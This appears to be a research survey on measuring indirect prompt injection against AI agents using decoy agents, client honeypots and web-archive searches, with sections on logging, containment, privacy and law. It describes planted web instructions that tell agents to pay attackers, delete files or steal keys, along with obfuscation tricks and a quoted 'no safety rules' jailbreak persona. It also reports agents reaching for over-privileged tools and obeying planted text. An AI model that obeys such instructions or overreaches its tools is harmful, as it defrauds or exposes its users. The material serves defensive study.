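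Stealing credentials is an ordinary goal of hacking and doesn't require a prompt. Flowise is an attractive target for this because, as Sekoia notes, such platforms connect language models to company databases, credentials and other tools. But the attempt to misuse the agent depended on language, because the intruder had to give the agent material to analyse.

Whether that attempt was a prompt injection depends on what the agent's owner had told it to do. If the owner had told it to answer only customers' questions, the intruder would have had to override that instruction. If it was a general assistant, he could simply have asked for help, which is closer to theft of model access. Sekoia's intruder tried to use an agent that was already there, unlike visitors to Zenity's decoys, who ran their own hacking agents on someone else's model server.

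An operator can make this distinction easier by giving a decoy agent a narrow job and something to protect, such as a fake customer database. The operator could then tell from the log whether a visitor wanted free help with his own work or tried to make the agent act against its owner. The log should also record which account the visitor used, because an intruder with a stolen password can give instructions as the owner, which would be hard to distinguish from the real owner's instructions on a real server.

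Sekoia's case is better evidence than Wiz's that someone tried to direct an agent through language, because Sekoia knows what kind of material the intruder submitted. But it involves one intruder at one server, so it can't show how often this happens.

### What a decoy agent must log

To prove that a prompt injection succeeded, an operator must show that hostile text reached the model, that the model acted because of it, and that the action had an effect. For instance, a decoy assistant that reads e-mail and can run commands might receive a message with hidden instructions, and a minute later a command might run on its machine.

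The operator should keep each message exactly as it arrived, including parts a person wouldn't see, and record its source and time, because a copy of the visible text might leave out the injected instructions. Recording only a detector's verdict isn't enough either. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that one detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in one set of simulated agent tasks and 66.9% in another, although it flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages. A detector from Horizon-Labs flagged 0.0% and 0.7% of the same two sets. Two operators with different detectors could therefore report very different numbers of attacks from identical traffic.

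The operator also needs the model's full context, meaning everything the model received before it acted: its standing instructions, the earlier conversation, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier tool calls. The new message may be harmless, and the malicious instructions may have come from a web page the agent read an hour earlier. The context would also show whether the operator's own setup had told the agent to run the command.

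Next, the operator has to record the tool call with all its inputs, along with the model's version and settings. Without a record of the call, the operator can't distinguish a command the model requested from one an intruder ran through a software flaw. Finally, the operator has to record the effect, such as a new process, a changed file or an outgoing connection. Some effects happen outside the decoy, such as the use of the stolen Amazon credentials that hrbrmstr described on rud.is (2026). A shared identifier should link all these records, because two visitors may use the decoy at the same time.

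An operator who only wants to count attempts needs just the exact input and its source, because a hostile message counts as an attempt even if the model ignores it.

Even complete logs show only that the command came after the message. The agent might have run it anyway. To test this, the operator can run the model again with the same context, some of the time with the suspicious instructions and some of the time without them. Models vary their answers, so each version needs several runs. If the model makes the tool call in a share p₁ of runs with the instructions and a share p₀ without them, the probability that the instructions caused a given call is at least

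(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

If the model makes the call in 18 of 20 runs with the instructions and 2 of 20 without, the probability is at least (0.9 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 89%. But with only 20 runs, the true rate without the instructions could be as high as 32%, which would reduce that lower bound to about 65%.

The operator should remove only the suspicious instructions, because an agent that loses a whole e-mail may behave differently even if those instructions had no effect. The operator should also run the test before the provider withdraws that version of the model. The MELON defence automates a similar test by rerunning the agent with key data hidden and comparing its behaviour. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) gives MELON's false-alarm rate as 9.28%, which is too high for a single alarm to count as proof.

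Another approach, which *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes but does not implement, is to label each piece of text with its source and carry the label through to the tool call. Ordinary software can keep the label when it copies text, but a language model writes new text. The operator would have to either label everything the model writes after reading an untrusted message, which would produce many false alarms, or look for copied strings, which would miss anything the model rephrased.

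### Decoy tools inside an agent

A simpler method is to give the agent a tool that no legitimate task requires and raise an alarm if the agent calls it. Munirathinam has added such a detector to an open-source program, with default tool names such as "admin_shell" and "internal_debug_console". He writes that an operator can treat any call to one of these tools as a confirmed indirect injection "with one hundred percent precision", meaning that every alarm would be correct. He supports this with 20 unit tests, which check that the software recognises a call but can't measure how often an agent calls the tool by mistake.

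Agents choose powerful tools even without an attacker's encouragement. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three limited tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. For example, an agent could answer a question about a calendar with a tool that reads only the calendar or with one that also reads e-mail and files. The researchers made the limited tools fail with temporary faults, such as connection errors, and counted the tasks in which an agent used a powerful tool before trying all three limited ones.

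Six of the eleven models chose a powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Failures made this choice more likely. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. *OverAct* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which agents call plausible but unnecessary tools that expose more private data than the request requires.

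These rates don't apply directly to decoy tools, because every powerful tool in the experiment could complete the task. But if an agent's normal shell keeps failing, it might try a decoy named "admin_shell" in search of a tool that works, even with no hostile text in its context.

Rassul and Rashid reduce this risk by choosing obviously malicious names. One of their three fake tools is presented as sending data to an attacker's server. They also planted fake credentials and flagged tool calls with unapproved inputs, such as transfers to unknown bank accounts. They ran 97 ordinary tasks five times each on GPT-4o-mini and got no false alarms in 485 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 0.79%, assuming repeats of the same task are independent. If the repeats always had the same result, the test would amount to 97 runs, and the upper limit would be about 3.8%.

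As with detecting AI agents at Palisade's login decoy, false alarms matter most when the thing being detected is rare. If one run in 1,000 contains an injection that leads the agent to call the decoy tool, and the agent calls it by mistake in 0.79% of the other runs, only 11% of alarms are real. For 99% of alarms to be real, the agent would have to make that mistake in only about one run in 100,000. A decoy agent has an advantage because it has no real users, so injections can make up a larger share of its runs. If one run in 20 contains a successful injection, 87% of alarms are real even at the 0.79% rate.

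If a decoy agent has tools with obviously malicious names, such as one for sending data to an attacker, a visitor who asks the agent to list its tools may conclude that it is a trap. More ordinary names would be less suspicious, but agents would be more likely to call those tools by mistake.

Decoy tools also miss most injections. In 512 attack runs on each of four models, Rassul and Rashid's fake tools raised 59 alarms on GPT-5-mini, 15 on GPT-4o-mini, 8 on DeepSeek-V3 and none on Llama 3.3. Many of the attacks failed and gave the fake tools nothing to detect, but the check on tool inputs raised at least 105 alarms on every model. An attacker who wants to send an e-mail or transfer money can use the agent's real tools. The check on inputs also misses e-mails sent to an approved contact.

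Some of the test attacks also told the agent to run a fake tool by name, which an outside attacker could do only after learning the name. In other tests, the researchers planted text warning the agent that a particular tool was a trap and telling it not to use it. The agents still called the fake tools 87 times, so a call is not reliable evidence of what the text asked for.

A call to a decoy tool on an open MCP server may not come from a model. Munirathinam's detector can also raise an alarm, with slightly lower confidence, when a message only mentions a decoy tool's name. For example, a visitor who asked what "admin_shell" does would trigger it. An operator who wants to count injections should therefore separate these alarms from actual calls and check each call against the model's context.

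## Sending decoys out to read: malicious pages and planted instructions

To find instructions planted on web pages, a decoy has to read the pages instead of waiting for attackers to connect. Researchers have been sending out decoys since 2005 to find web pages that attack browsers, and their studies are the closest precedent for measuring indirect prompt injection.

### Browsers as decoys

A client honeypot is a decoy that visits pages or opens files to see whether they attack it. An ordinary honeypot is a server, and the attacker's machine is the client that connects to it. A Microsoft group led by Yi-Min Wang reversed these roles. In CRN's *Microsoft's HoneyMonkeys Show Patching Windows Works*, Wang described a setting in which "the client is the vulnerable one".

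Wang, Beck and colleagues (2006), in *Automated Web Patrol with Strider HoneyMonkeys*, ran Internet Explorer inside virtual machines, simulated computers that can be deleted after an infection. A small program opened each page and waited about two minutes without clicking anything, even to approve an installation. If a program file or an important Windows setting then changed outside the browser's own folders, the page must have attacked the machine. The test didn't require knowing which flaw the page used, so it could also catch attacks on flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed.

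To save time, each virtual machine first opened up to ten pages at once. If something changed, the system reopened the pages one at a time in clean machines to find the page that caused the change.

The researchers tested two lists of pages. The first had 16,190 suspicious addresses, many of them connected with sites known for installing spyware, and 207 (1.28%) attacked an unpatched Windows XP machine. The second had the million pages that a search engine's users clicked most, and 710 (0.071%) attacked. The rate was 18 times higher on the suspicious list, so a client honeypot's hit rate means little without a description of the pages it visited.

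Many of the 207 pages only redirected the browser to other pages that carried out the attack. The team followed these redirects and found 752 pages on 288 sites that took part in the attacks.

The results also depended on how vulnerable the decoy was. Of the 752 pages, 688 could break into an older version of Windows XP without updates, and 204 into a newer version without updates. Only 17 could break into the newer version with updates up to early 2005, and none into a fully updated machine. An operator who ran only fully updated decoys that June would have concluded that all 752 pages were harmless. In early July, one of the pages began using a flaw that had no fix yet, and 26 of the 752 were using it within five days.

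### Share of pages and share of searches

Google later applied the method to a much larger collection, starting from billions of pages in its own copy of the web (Provos, Mavrommatis and colleagues, 2008, *All Your iFRAMEs Point to Us*). That was far too many to open in virtual machines, so a program scored about a billion pages a day for signs such as scrambled scripts and hidden frames that load content from elsewhere. At the chosen threshold, it flagged about 60% of malicious pages and about one in 1,000 harmless ones.

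Virtual machines running unpatched Internet Explorer then opened about a million of the remaining pages a day. The researchers called a page malicious only if the machine's state changed and at least one antivirus program flagged something the page had sent. Between January and October 2007, they checked 66.5 million pages and found 3.4 million that were malicious, on 181,699 sites.

That is 5% of the pages checked, but the share of the whole web was much lower, because the first program had picked out the most suspicious pages. The first program had also missed roughly 40% of the malicious pages.

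To estimate the risk to users, Provos and colleagues counted searches instead of pages and found that about 1.3% of Google searches returned at least one malicious page. The share of results that are malicious can be much lower, because each search returns several results. For example, if each search returned ten results and each result independently had a 0.13% chance of being malicious, about 1.3% of searches would include at least one malicious result.

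The share of searches also differs from the share of pages because people see some pages far more often than others. If page i receives vᵢ visits, and hᵢ is 1 for a hostile page and 0 for a harmless one, the share of visits that meet a hostile page is

Σ vᵢhᵢ / Σ vᵢ.

This equals the share of malicious pages only if a page's popularity is unrelated to whether it is malicious. The two shares can differ widely. Only about 2% of the malicious sites delivered their attack through advertisements, but these sites accounted for 12% of the malicious search results. On average, they each appeared nearly seven times as often as a malicious site without such advertisements, because advertisers prefer popular sites.

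AI agents also find many pages by searching, so the same reasoning applies to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two such campaigns that the security company Zscaler discovered. The attackers pushed their pages up the search results, then waited for agents to read them. These campaigns would add very little to a count of malicious pages, no matter how many agents found them through a search.

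### What people plant on web pages

To find planted instructions, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2 to 3 billion pages a month, for phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most of the initial matches were educational material about prompt injection. Google then used its Gemini model to check whether the text fit the subject of the page or seemed out of place, and people reviewed the remaining matches.

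Google sorted the rest by purpose. Some were pranks, such as an invisible instruction that changes an assistant's tone, and some were meant to add useful context to summaries of the page. Others promoted a business. Some were meant to keep AI agents away, including one that sent them to a second page that loads text forever. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several instructions telling the agent to delete its user's files.

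Google published no counts for these categories, but Khodayari and colleagues did. They searched about half of the archive's October 2025 copy and added 3,312 instructions from Censys and Shodan, for a total of 15,387.

| Purpose | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt the model's output | 8,469 | 6,987 | 1,840 |
| Restrict use of personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
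| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
| Run a harmful command | 157 | 141 | 24 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | 10 |

*Main purposes of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found. One instruction can have several purposes.*

Most of these instructions come from website owners who dislike AI crawlers. In the Common Crawl data, the site's own operator wrote 81% of them. The attempts that would most worry an agent's owner are extremely rare. Even if all ten pages with instructions to steal data came from Common Crawl, they would make up one in every 120 million pages there.

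The number of hosts overstates how many people are involved. The template that tells a model to repeat a fixed string endlessly appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts. Instructions in a header called X-LLM, which the server sends before the page itself, appear on 1,017. These are probably almost all the same hosts, in which case one operator or one default software setting could account for half the hosts in the study.

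Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* reports more alarming figures. In the company's own monitoring data, 28.6% of the attacks tried to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% tried to destroy data and 9.5% tried to get past AI content moderation. By comparison, harmful commands make up about 1% of the instructions Khodayari and colleagues found. The two categories are not identical, but a larger reason for the gap is probably that a security company's monitoring does not sample the web at random.

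Unit 42 doesn't report how many pages its percentages describe, but there must have been more than 250. Addresses ending in .dev made up 4.3% of the total and those ending in .org made up 4.0%. Allowing for rounding, these shares differ by less than 0.4 percentage points. The difference is at least one address, so one address is less than 0.4% of the total. The total could be far larger than 250.

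Forcepoint, another security company, published ten examples in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, 2026). The company found them by searching for four phrases, including "If you are an LLM". Two of the examples were meant to obtain money, one to delete files, one to steal a key and one to send an agent to a site's administration page. The other five were meant to stop the model from responding, alter its output or promote the site.

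Forcepoint and Unit 42 both list a page that tells agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. The overlap between their lists can't support a capture-recapture estimate, because each company published only selected examples of what it found.

### Skill and growth

Google judged the attacks unsophisticated. It found few that used the methods researchers had published in 2025 for stealing data through prompt injection, and its example of attempted theft was a website author's experiment. Forcepoint's example may not be a real attempt either. Its text asks for a secret key but also tells the model not to reveal "the flag", a term from hacking contests, so the page may be part of a puzzle.

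In Unit 42's best example, a page selling supposed military glasses contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. The page's creator had labelled the attempts in the code by method, including zero-size text, encoded text and the use of several languages. Unit 42 calls this the first reported attack of its kind, but knows of no case in which one fooled a working advertisement checker. The attacks in its data are cruder overall, and 85.2% rely on what it calls social engineering, such as claims of authority or urgency.

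Sewani infers from wording shared between sites that attackers are using organised tools, but this is weak evidence because people can copy a phrase from an article or another site. Khodayari and colleagues found heavy reuse of templates but no evidence of coordination. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

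Only Google measured growth directly. Its detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but this is hard to interpret without the underlying counts. A rise from 25 pages to 33 could easily be chance, while a rise from 2,500 to 3,300 could not, unless most of the pages belonged to a few sites. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of Common Crawl's monthly copies, which varies between 2 and 3 billion pages.

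Khodayari and colleagues took the pages that had planted instructions in October 2025 and checked older copies in the Internet Archive. Of those with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already had instructions. This shows that many planted instructions last for a long time, so an agent could meet the same one repeatedly. The figure can't be used to calculate how much the total grew over the year, because the method leaves out pages that had instructions in 2024 but no longer had them in October 2025, as well as new pages with no older copy.

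More capable attackers may have appeared since these searches. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to target AI agents with planted instructions. The Zscaler campaigns are more purposeful than most of what the searches found. In one, an attacker used a fake documentation page for a Python library to tell coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. The page then gave them steps for paying the attacker in cryptocurrency.

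### Searching text or sending an agent

A text search covers far more pages than an agent could. Khodayari and colleagues checked 1.2 billion addresses against 3,963 phrases in about four weeks. HoneyMonkey's 20 machines, at their original speed of up to 4,000 pages each per day, would have needed about 41 years to visit that many. An agent that reads random pages would also find very few planted instructions, because pages containing them are rare.

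A search for known phrases misses disguised text. The advertisement page that Unit 42 found replaced Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, put invisible characters inside words and split commands between parts of the page. One script decoded an instruction only after the page had loaded, and another drew text as a picture, so an archive of the page's original code contains neither text in readable form. A search still has a good chance of catching a page like this, because it has to match only one of the page's 24 attempts. Khodayari and colleagues say their search could also miss instructions in languages other than English, and they describe their count as a lower bound.

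An agent with a browser would run the scripts and read what they produced, and its operator could see whether it followed the planted instructions. Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models would do so, using 100 different instructions from their collection. They gave 13 models the pages in four formats, asked for a summary, and checked all 5,200 responses by hand.

The models followed the planted instruction in 81 cases, or 1.6%. They obeyed in 3.9% of runs when they received only the page's text, but in 1.1% when they received its full code. The researchers attribute this gap to the fact that models can see from the code which text is hidden from people, while in plain text the instruction looks like any other sentence. Small models given plain text obeyed most often, in 8% of runs. Models given the raw server response obeyed in only 0.2% of runs, partly because a quarter of those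 runs ended in an error, mostly from responses that were too long for the model.

A decoy agent's success count therefore depends on its model and on how its software prepares the page, just as HoneyMonkey's count depended on Windows updates. Zscaler ran its own agent with 26 models against the two campaigns it had found. In the first, four models made the fraudulent payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, so a decoy using any of the other 22 would have recorded no payment. In the second, a fake version of a cryptocurrency service contained text telling agents that it was the authoritative site. Two models treated it as authoritative, but neither did when it could compare the fake with the real site.

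Chance adds to the problem because a model may ignore an instruction on one visit and follow it on the next. If every instruction had a 1.6% chance of working on each visit, an agent would need about 44 visits to a page to have an even chance of obeying at least once. To count attempts as well as successes, the operator has to search the text the agent received, which has the same problems with wording as any text search.

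HoneyMonkey could treat a program installed by the browser itself as proof of an attack, because a browser should never do that. Such proof is harder to get with an agent, whose job is to take actions. If its owner asked only for a summary and the agent tries to send money, the page is the likely cause. But if the page gets the agent to recommend a product, no file changes and the log shows an ordinary answer. The operator would have to compare that answer with the ones the agent gives when the page doesn't contain the instruction. Promotion is far more common than theft, so a decoy monitored only for suspicious actions would miss most successful manipulation.

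The two-stage method of Provos and colleagues suggests a way to combine the approaches, in which a text search could choose pages for the agent to read. If the agent read only those pages, it would miss everything the search missed. Provos and colleagues also regularly sent several hundred thousand other addresses for detailed checks, some chosen at random, and random checks can reveal what the first stage overlooks.

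For planted instructions, that sample would have to be very large. Suppose an agent reads 300,000 random pages that the text search had passed as clean, and finds nothing. We could then say with 95% confidence that the search misses no more than about ten pages per million. But the search found only eight per million, so it could still be missing more pages than it finds. Reading 3 million pages and finding nothing would lower the limit to about one per million.

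### Pages served only to agents

A website can send different pages to different visitors. Wang and colleagues expected attackers to use this against HoneyMonkey by blocking its addresses, testing for a virtual machine, or withholding the attack until the visitor answered a question that only a person would answer. They planned to use changing addresses from several internet providers, so that a site that blocked those addresses would also lose many real victims. They also built a version that ran on ordinary machines rather than virtual ones.

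An attacker who targets AI agents can hide the planted instructions from everyone else. Khodayari and colleagues warn that a site could show planted text only to certain agents and give ordinary crawlers a harmless page, so Common Crawl would contain only the harmless version. The site could recognise an agent by the name its software gives, its network address or how it moves through the site.

Their own data show how hard this is to detect. In January 2026 they used an automated browser to revisit pages where they had found instructions in the visible part of the code. The instruction was gone in about a third of cases (1,583 of 4,608). The owner might have removed it, or the site might have recognised the automated browser and hidden the instruction. The researchers reloaded pages in an ordinary browser to check, but that can't reveal instructions shown only to AI agents, because neither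 browser was operated by an AI agent.

A better test would be to fetch each page at nearly the same time with an archive-style crawler, an ordinary browser and a decoy agent, and keep the copies. Pages also differ between visits for innocent reasons, such as rotating advertisements, so the operator would need several copies from each of the three. An instruction that appears in every copy the agent receives and in none of the others is probably meant for agents.

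The decoy must also look like an agent that people use. If a site serves its malicious page only to one company's shopping agent, a home-made agent on a university network will receive the harmless page. Some site owners already address particular products. Khodayari and colleagues found headers named X-ChatGPT and X-OpenAI on three hosts, though any crawler could read them.

### E-mail, code and social networks

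Searches of the public web miss many of the places where agents read. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that instructions can reach a model through any data or tools it uses, possibly without the user typing anything. For an assistant that reads a user's e-mail, the inbox matters more than the web.

The obvious precedent for e-mail is the spam trap, an unused address that its operator leaves where spammers' address-collecting programs will find it. All mail sent to it is suspect, as is all traffic to an ordinary honeypot. A decoy agent could read this mail, and the operator could record the messages that contain instructions for AI and how the agent reacts to them. A trap that reuses somebody's abandoned address would receive more mail, but some of it would be legitimate mail for the previous owner.

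Traps mostly attract bulk mail. Someone who wants a particular company's files will write to people who work there, and a trap will never receive that message. The measured attack rate also depends on where in the mail system the operator counts messages. Suppose a trap receives 10,000 messages in a month, 20 of which contain planted instructions, for a rate of 0.2%. If a normal spam filter would stop 9,900 of the 10,000, including 19 of the 20 attacks, an agent behind the filter would read 100 messages, one of them hostile, for a rate of 1%.

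Coding agents read documentation, code comments and bug reports from strangers. Much of this is public, so researchers can search it as they search web pages, but false matches would be a serious problem. Google's example of a harmless match was a page on the code-sharing site GitHub that collects attack phrases for researchers. Researchers would also need to weight matches by how widely a project is used, since one hostile instruction in a library that thousands of agents install could do more harm than hundreds in projects that nobody opens. A decoy agent could install popular libraries and follow their instructions, and a decoy project that accepts bug reports could wait for attackers to send it instructions.

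Attacks on social networks are difficult to measure for different reasons, especially where the members are AI agents. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login, and Google has left social media for a separate study. A decoy agent would need an account, and the number of attacks it saw would depend on whom it followed and how the site ranked posts. Agents might also repeat a hostile post in their own words. If one person's instruction leads 500 agents to repost it, counting posts would give 501 attacks, so the operator should trace each instruction to its first appearance where possible.

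In the Common Crawl data, Khodayari and colleagues found 220 planted instructions in comments and similar text that outsiders had added to forums, blogs and social media, on 127 pages across 81 hosts. They found another 2,124 in posted material such as job advertisements, on 25 hosts. Across all their sources, 48 instructions tried to promote a job candidate, presumably to software that screens applicants. These counts cover only public pages, and the researchers don't report how many comments or advertisements they searched, so they give no rate for either.

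## Privacy, harm to third parties and the law

A decoy can collect private material from people who have attacked nobody. On 31 August 2026, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which runs decoys and reports daily on attacks, described a decoy Ollama server that one of its analysts had set up. The server listed a few unremarkable models, but strangers later requested models it had never offered. Ullrich (2026), in *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, September 1st, 2026*, thinks that someone found the server and advertised it to customers as a far better model, such as the latest version of Anthropic's Opus.

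A coding agent then sent the decoy a real working session. According to OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, a summary of the report, the session included its earlier history, file system output, the working directories and a list of the tools on the developer's machine. Coding agents routinely send such material with their requests, so the analyst didn't need a trick to obtain it.

The decoy didn't make the agent run any tools. A malicious server could have made it run them if the agent was set to act without asking, according to Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026). Even a canned reply could do harm if the agent copied it into someone's program. An error message is safer, though it probably ends the session.

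### Whose data the operator holds

Much of a captured session may belong to people who never connected to the decoy. A developer who connects to get a cheap model may send code his employer owns, project history that names his colleagues, and test files that contain customers' details. The session may also include working passwords.

An operator who just wants to count visitors needs to record only the time, the source, the model requested and a label such as "coding session". A program can extract these and delete the rest. Proving that a prompt injection succeeded requires the exact text and the model's full context. One compromise would be to encrypt everything on arrival and delete it after perhaps 30 days, except for messages that bear on an attack, which would be kept longer.

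Some captured text is safe to publish because it identifies nobody. For example, Lenhard printed a prompt from Vectoral's decoys in which a visitor tells the model that it is "GHOST-UNIT" and no longer has any safety rules. But a coding session could identify its owner even without names, because one distinctive line of code can lead a reader to the project it came from.

The developer would benefit from a warning, since Security Arsenal advises replacing every password in a session that reached a hostile server. But the address in the log may belong to the reseller, so the operator may have to read the session to find out whom to warn, which intrudes further on the developer's privacy. If the session contains an API key, the operator can report the key to its issuer, which can cancel it and contact the owner. Testing whether the key works would be unauthorised use.

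Captured material can also concern future victims. The intruder at Sekoia's decoy gave its agent reconnaissance about possible targets, and those organisations would presumably want to know about it.

### Keeping a hijacked decoy from attacking others

An intruder who takes over a decoy can use it against other people. Blocking all its outgoing traffic prevents most of this, but also alerts the intruder that something is wrong. In *GQ*, Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011) describe a system they developed and ran for six years to deal with this problem. It was a "farm" of machines that the researchers usually infected on purpose, often with spam-sending software. The software needed an internet connection to fetch its orders and do much worth studying, but an unrestricted connection would have let it send real spam.

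All traffic in GQ passed through a gateway, which got instructions for each new connection from a separate server. The server could let the connection through, slow it down, block it, redirect it to a different machine or change its contents.

For each new type of malware, the researchers first diverted all outgoing traffic to a machine that accepted any message but never gave a meaningful answer, and studied what the malware tried to send. They then allowed the narrowest set of connections the malware seemed to use to fetch instructions, ran it again, and repeated this until it worked normally without reaching any victims.

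One of GQ's activity reports shows how little traffic it had to let out. GQ let a machine infected with the spam program Grum make 682 connections to Grum's command server, and diverted another 144,997 connections, all attempts to send mail, to a fake mail server. Fewer than 0.5% of the machine's connections reached their original destination. GQ's most elaborate fake mail server could also copy the greeting of the real server that the malware was trying to reach, to be more convincing.

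Containment also protects the measurements. Kreibich and colleagues warn that if a research machine attacks others, other networks may blocklist it, and the malware may behave differently once its connections start failing.

GQ had no automatic way to check that its rules worked as intended, and it relied on the malware being unable to break out of its virtual machine. Botlab, a study of spam botnets, concluded that safe containment was impossible and stopped analysing new malware, because even a harmless-looking message to a botnet could cause other infected machines to send harmful traffic.

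At the other extreme, Hammouchi and Lenzini had the operating system block every new outgoing connection from their InferD decoys, so even a bug in the decoy software couldn't turn a decoy into a relay for attacks. They argue that this design settles the ethical question because it burdens no one who isn't already breaking in or scanning. The coding session is a counterexample, because the developer may have believed he was using a legitimate service, and a decoy with no outgoing connections could have recorded his data just as easily.

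### When the decoy is an agent

GQ could divert spam easily because mail normally uses its own port. An agent's harmful actions are harder to separate from its harmless ones, since it would use the same tool to send a meeting reminder and a fraudulent invoice. The safest approach is to keep all the agent's effects inside a simulated environment, with fake colleagues, a fake bank and a private copy of a social network.

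| Action | Contained version | How an attacker could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Send an e-mail | A fake mail server accepts it and reports success | A message to his own address never arrives |
| Pay someone | A fake bank records the payment | No money arrives |
| Post in public | The post appears only inside the decoy | He can't see it from another account |
| Send data to a website | A fake website accepts the data | His own website receives nothing |
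| Look up a hostname | The operator allows a few real lookups | He would notice only if he needed many |

*One way to apply GQ's approach to a decoy agent.*

Most of these restrictions should have little effect on a count of successful injections. If a hostile message makes the agent call its e-mail tool to forward the inbox, the tool call and the model's context are sufficient evidence, so no mail has to be sent. But the operator won't see what the attacker would have done next, and an attacker who checks for results may recognise the decoy. Allowing a few real hostname lookups seems worthwhile, because attackers often use them to test whether a command ran, and a lookup from a machine with only fake data can do little harm.

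The operator could also allow one outgoing message per address, as long as it contains only text the operator wrote beforehand, including a canary credential. If someone uses the credential, the operator learns that the message reached a thief. The address might belong to an innocent person, who would receive one puzzling e-mail.

Limiting the number of actions, as GQ did with connections, works better against floods than against fraud. With a limit of five e-mails a day each, 100 decoys could still send 15,000 in a month, and one e-mail could be enough to cheat someone out of their savings. Decoys should therefore never make real payments or public posts.

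Using an agent as a decoy also makes the operator more responsible for what happens. GQ's machines ran software that criminals had written, but a decoy agent's model writes the fraudulent message itself, and the operator pays for it. Even a decoy that offers only a model can help an attacker if the model works. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three attackers who used decoys this way.

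### Deceiving people who have not consented

Computer security researchers have their own ethical guidelines for such work, *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich and Kenneally, 2012). The report came from a commission that the US Department of Homeland Security set up in 2010 after ethical failures in the field, according to *Four principles*, part of Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*. It takes three principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, which concerned medical and behavioural research, and adds a fourth about law and the public interest. *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally, 2013) is a companion that explains how to apply them.

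Respect for persons normally requires informed consent, but a decoy can't ask for it without revealing itself. American rules on research with human subjects let a review board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must tell participants afterwards. A decoy that records scans and password guesses can plausibly meet these conditions, but the case for a waiver is much weaker if it stores a stranger's source code. The Menlo Report also applies respect for persons to people who aren't research subjects but are affected by the research, such as the developer's colleagues. After the study, the operator could replace the decoy with a page explaining what it was and how to request deletion of data.

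Beneficence means weighing likely benefits against likely harms and reducing the harms. Recording an attack has a clear benefit, but keeping the full text of every innocent session adds risk for little gain. Methods that extract extra information, such as the planted text in Palisade's login decoy, need a stronger justification than passive recording.

Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits. People who can't afford official access to a model, or live where its provider doesn't sell it, are probably more likely to use a reseller and so to have their data logged by a decoy. The benefits may go mainly to security companies and their customers. Publishing the findings and warning people whose secrets have leaked would share the benefits more widely.

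Under the principle of respect for law and public interest, researchers should check the relevant laws, be open about their methods and be accountable for their actions. An operator can publish how many decoys there were, what they recorded and how long the data will be kept, but publishing the addresses of working decoys would spoil them.

### Entrapment

Entrapment rules normally apply to a private researcher's decoy only if the researcher acted for the police or under their direction. In American federal law, entrapment is a defence for someone whom the government persuaded to commit a crime they weren't already disposed to commit. English courts instead stop the prosecution if the state went too far in creating the crime. Both rules exist because the state should not create crimes and then punish people for them, and a private researcher can't prosecute anyone on the state's behalf.

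Offering someone an ordinary opportunity to commit a crime usually isn't entrapment, even when the police do it. An operator who leaves a server open and waits for visitors hasn't persuaded anyone to attack it. A successful entrapment defence helps the accused but doesn't make the operator guilty of anything, so privacy and computer misuse laws are a more practical concern for the operator.

The ethical concerns are broader than the legal ones. Hammouchi and Lenzini list the usual conditions for acceptable deception, one of which is that a decoy must not entrap people who would not otherwise have acted. Posting a working key in a chat group and inviting people to use it comes closer to breaking that condition than leaving the key in an obscure file. The invitation also spoils the measurement, because solicited attacks are poor evidence of how often people attack unprompted.

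### Addresses and prompts in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a living person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. An IP address can qualify even if the operator doesn't know whose it is. In *Breyer v Germany* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a dynamic IP address, which changes over time, was personal data for a website's owner if the owner had legal means of identifying the user through the internet provider. The court noted that such means exist when a website reports a cyberattack to the authorities, and a honeypot operator is in a similar position. Many visitors to decoys use rented cloud machines, which may belong to companies rather than people, but an operator usually can't tell which addresses are exempt.

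Under the GDPR, operators can usually collect these addresses on the ground of "legitimate interests", which requires them to show that the processing is necessary and that people's rights don't outweigh the purpose. The regulation's preamble names network security as such an interest. This argument is strong for an address and a login attempt but weaker for a stranger's coding session, which may contain far more than the purpose requires. Health information and some other sensitive data need a further legal ground. Data about criminal offences are restricted separately, which may affect how a private company labels an address as criminal.

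If the GDPR applied to Vectoral's decoys, the company would also need to justify using private content captured by accident, as well as attacks, for its fraud-detection models. The regulation can apply even to an operator outside Europe who monitors the behaviour of people in the EU.

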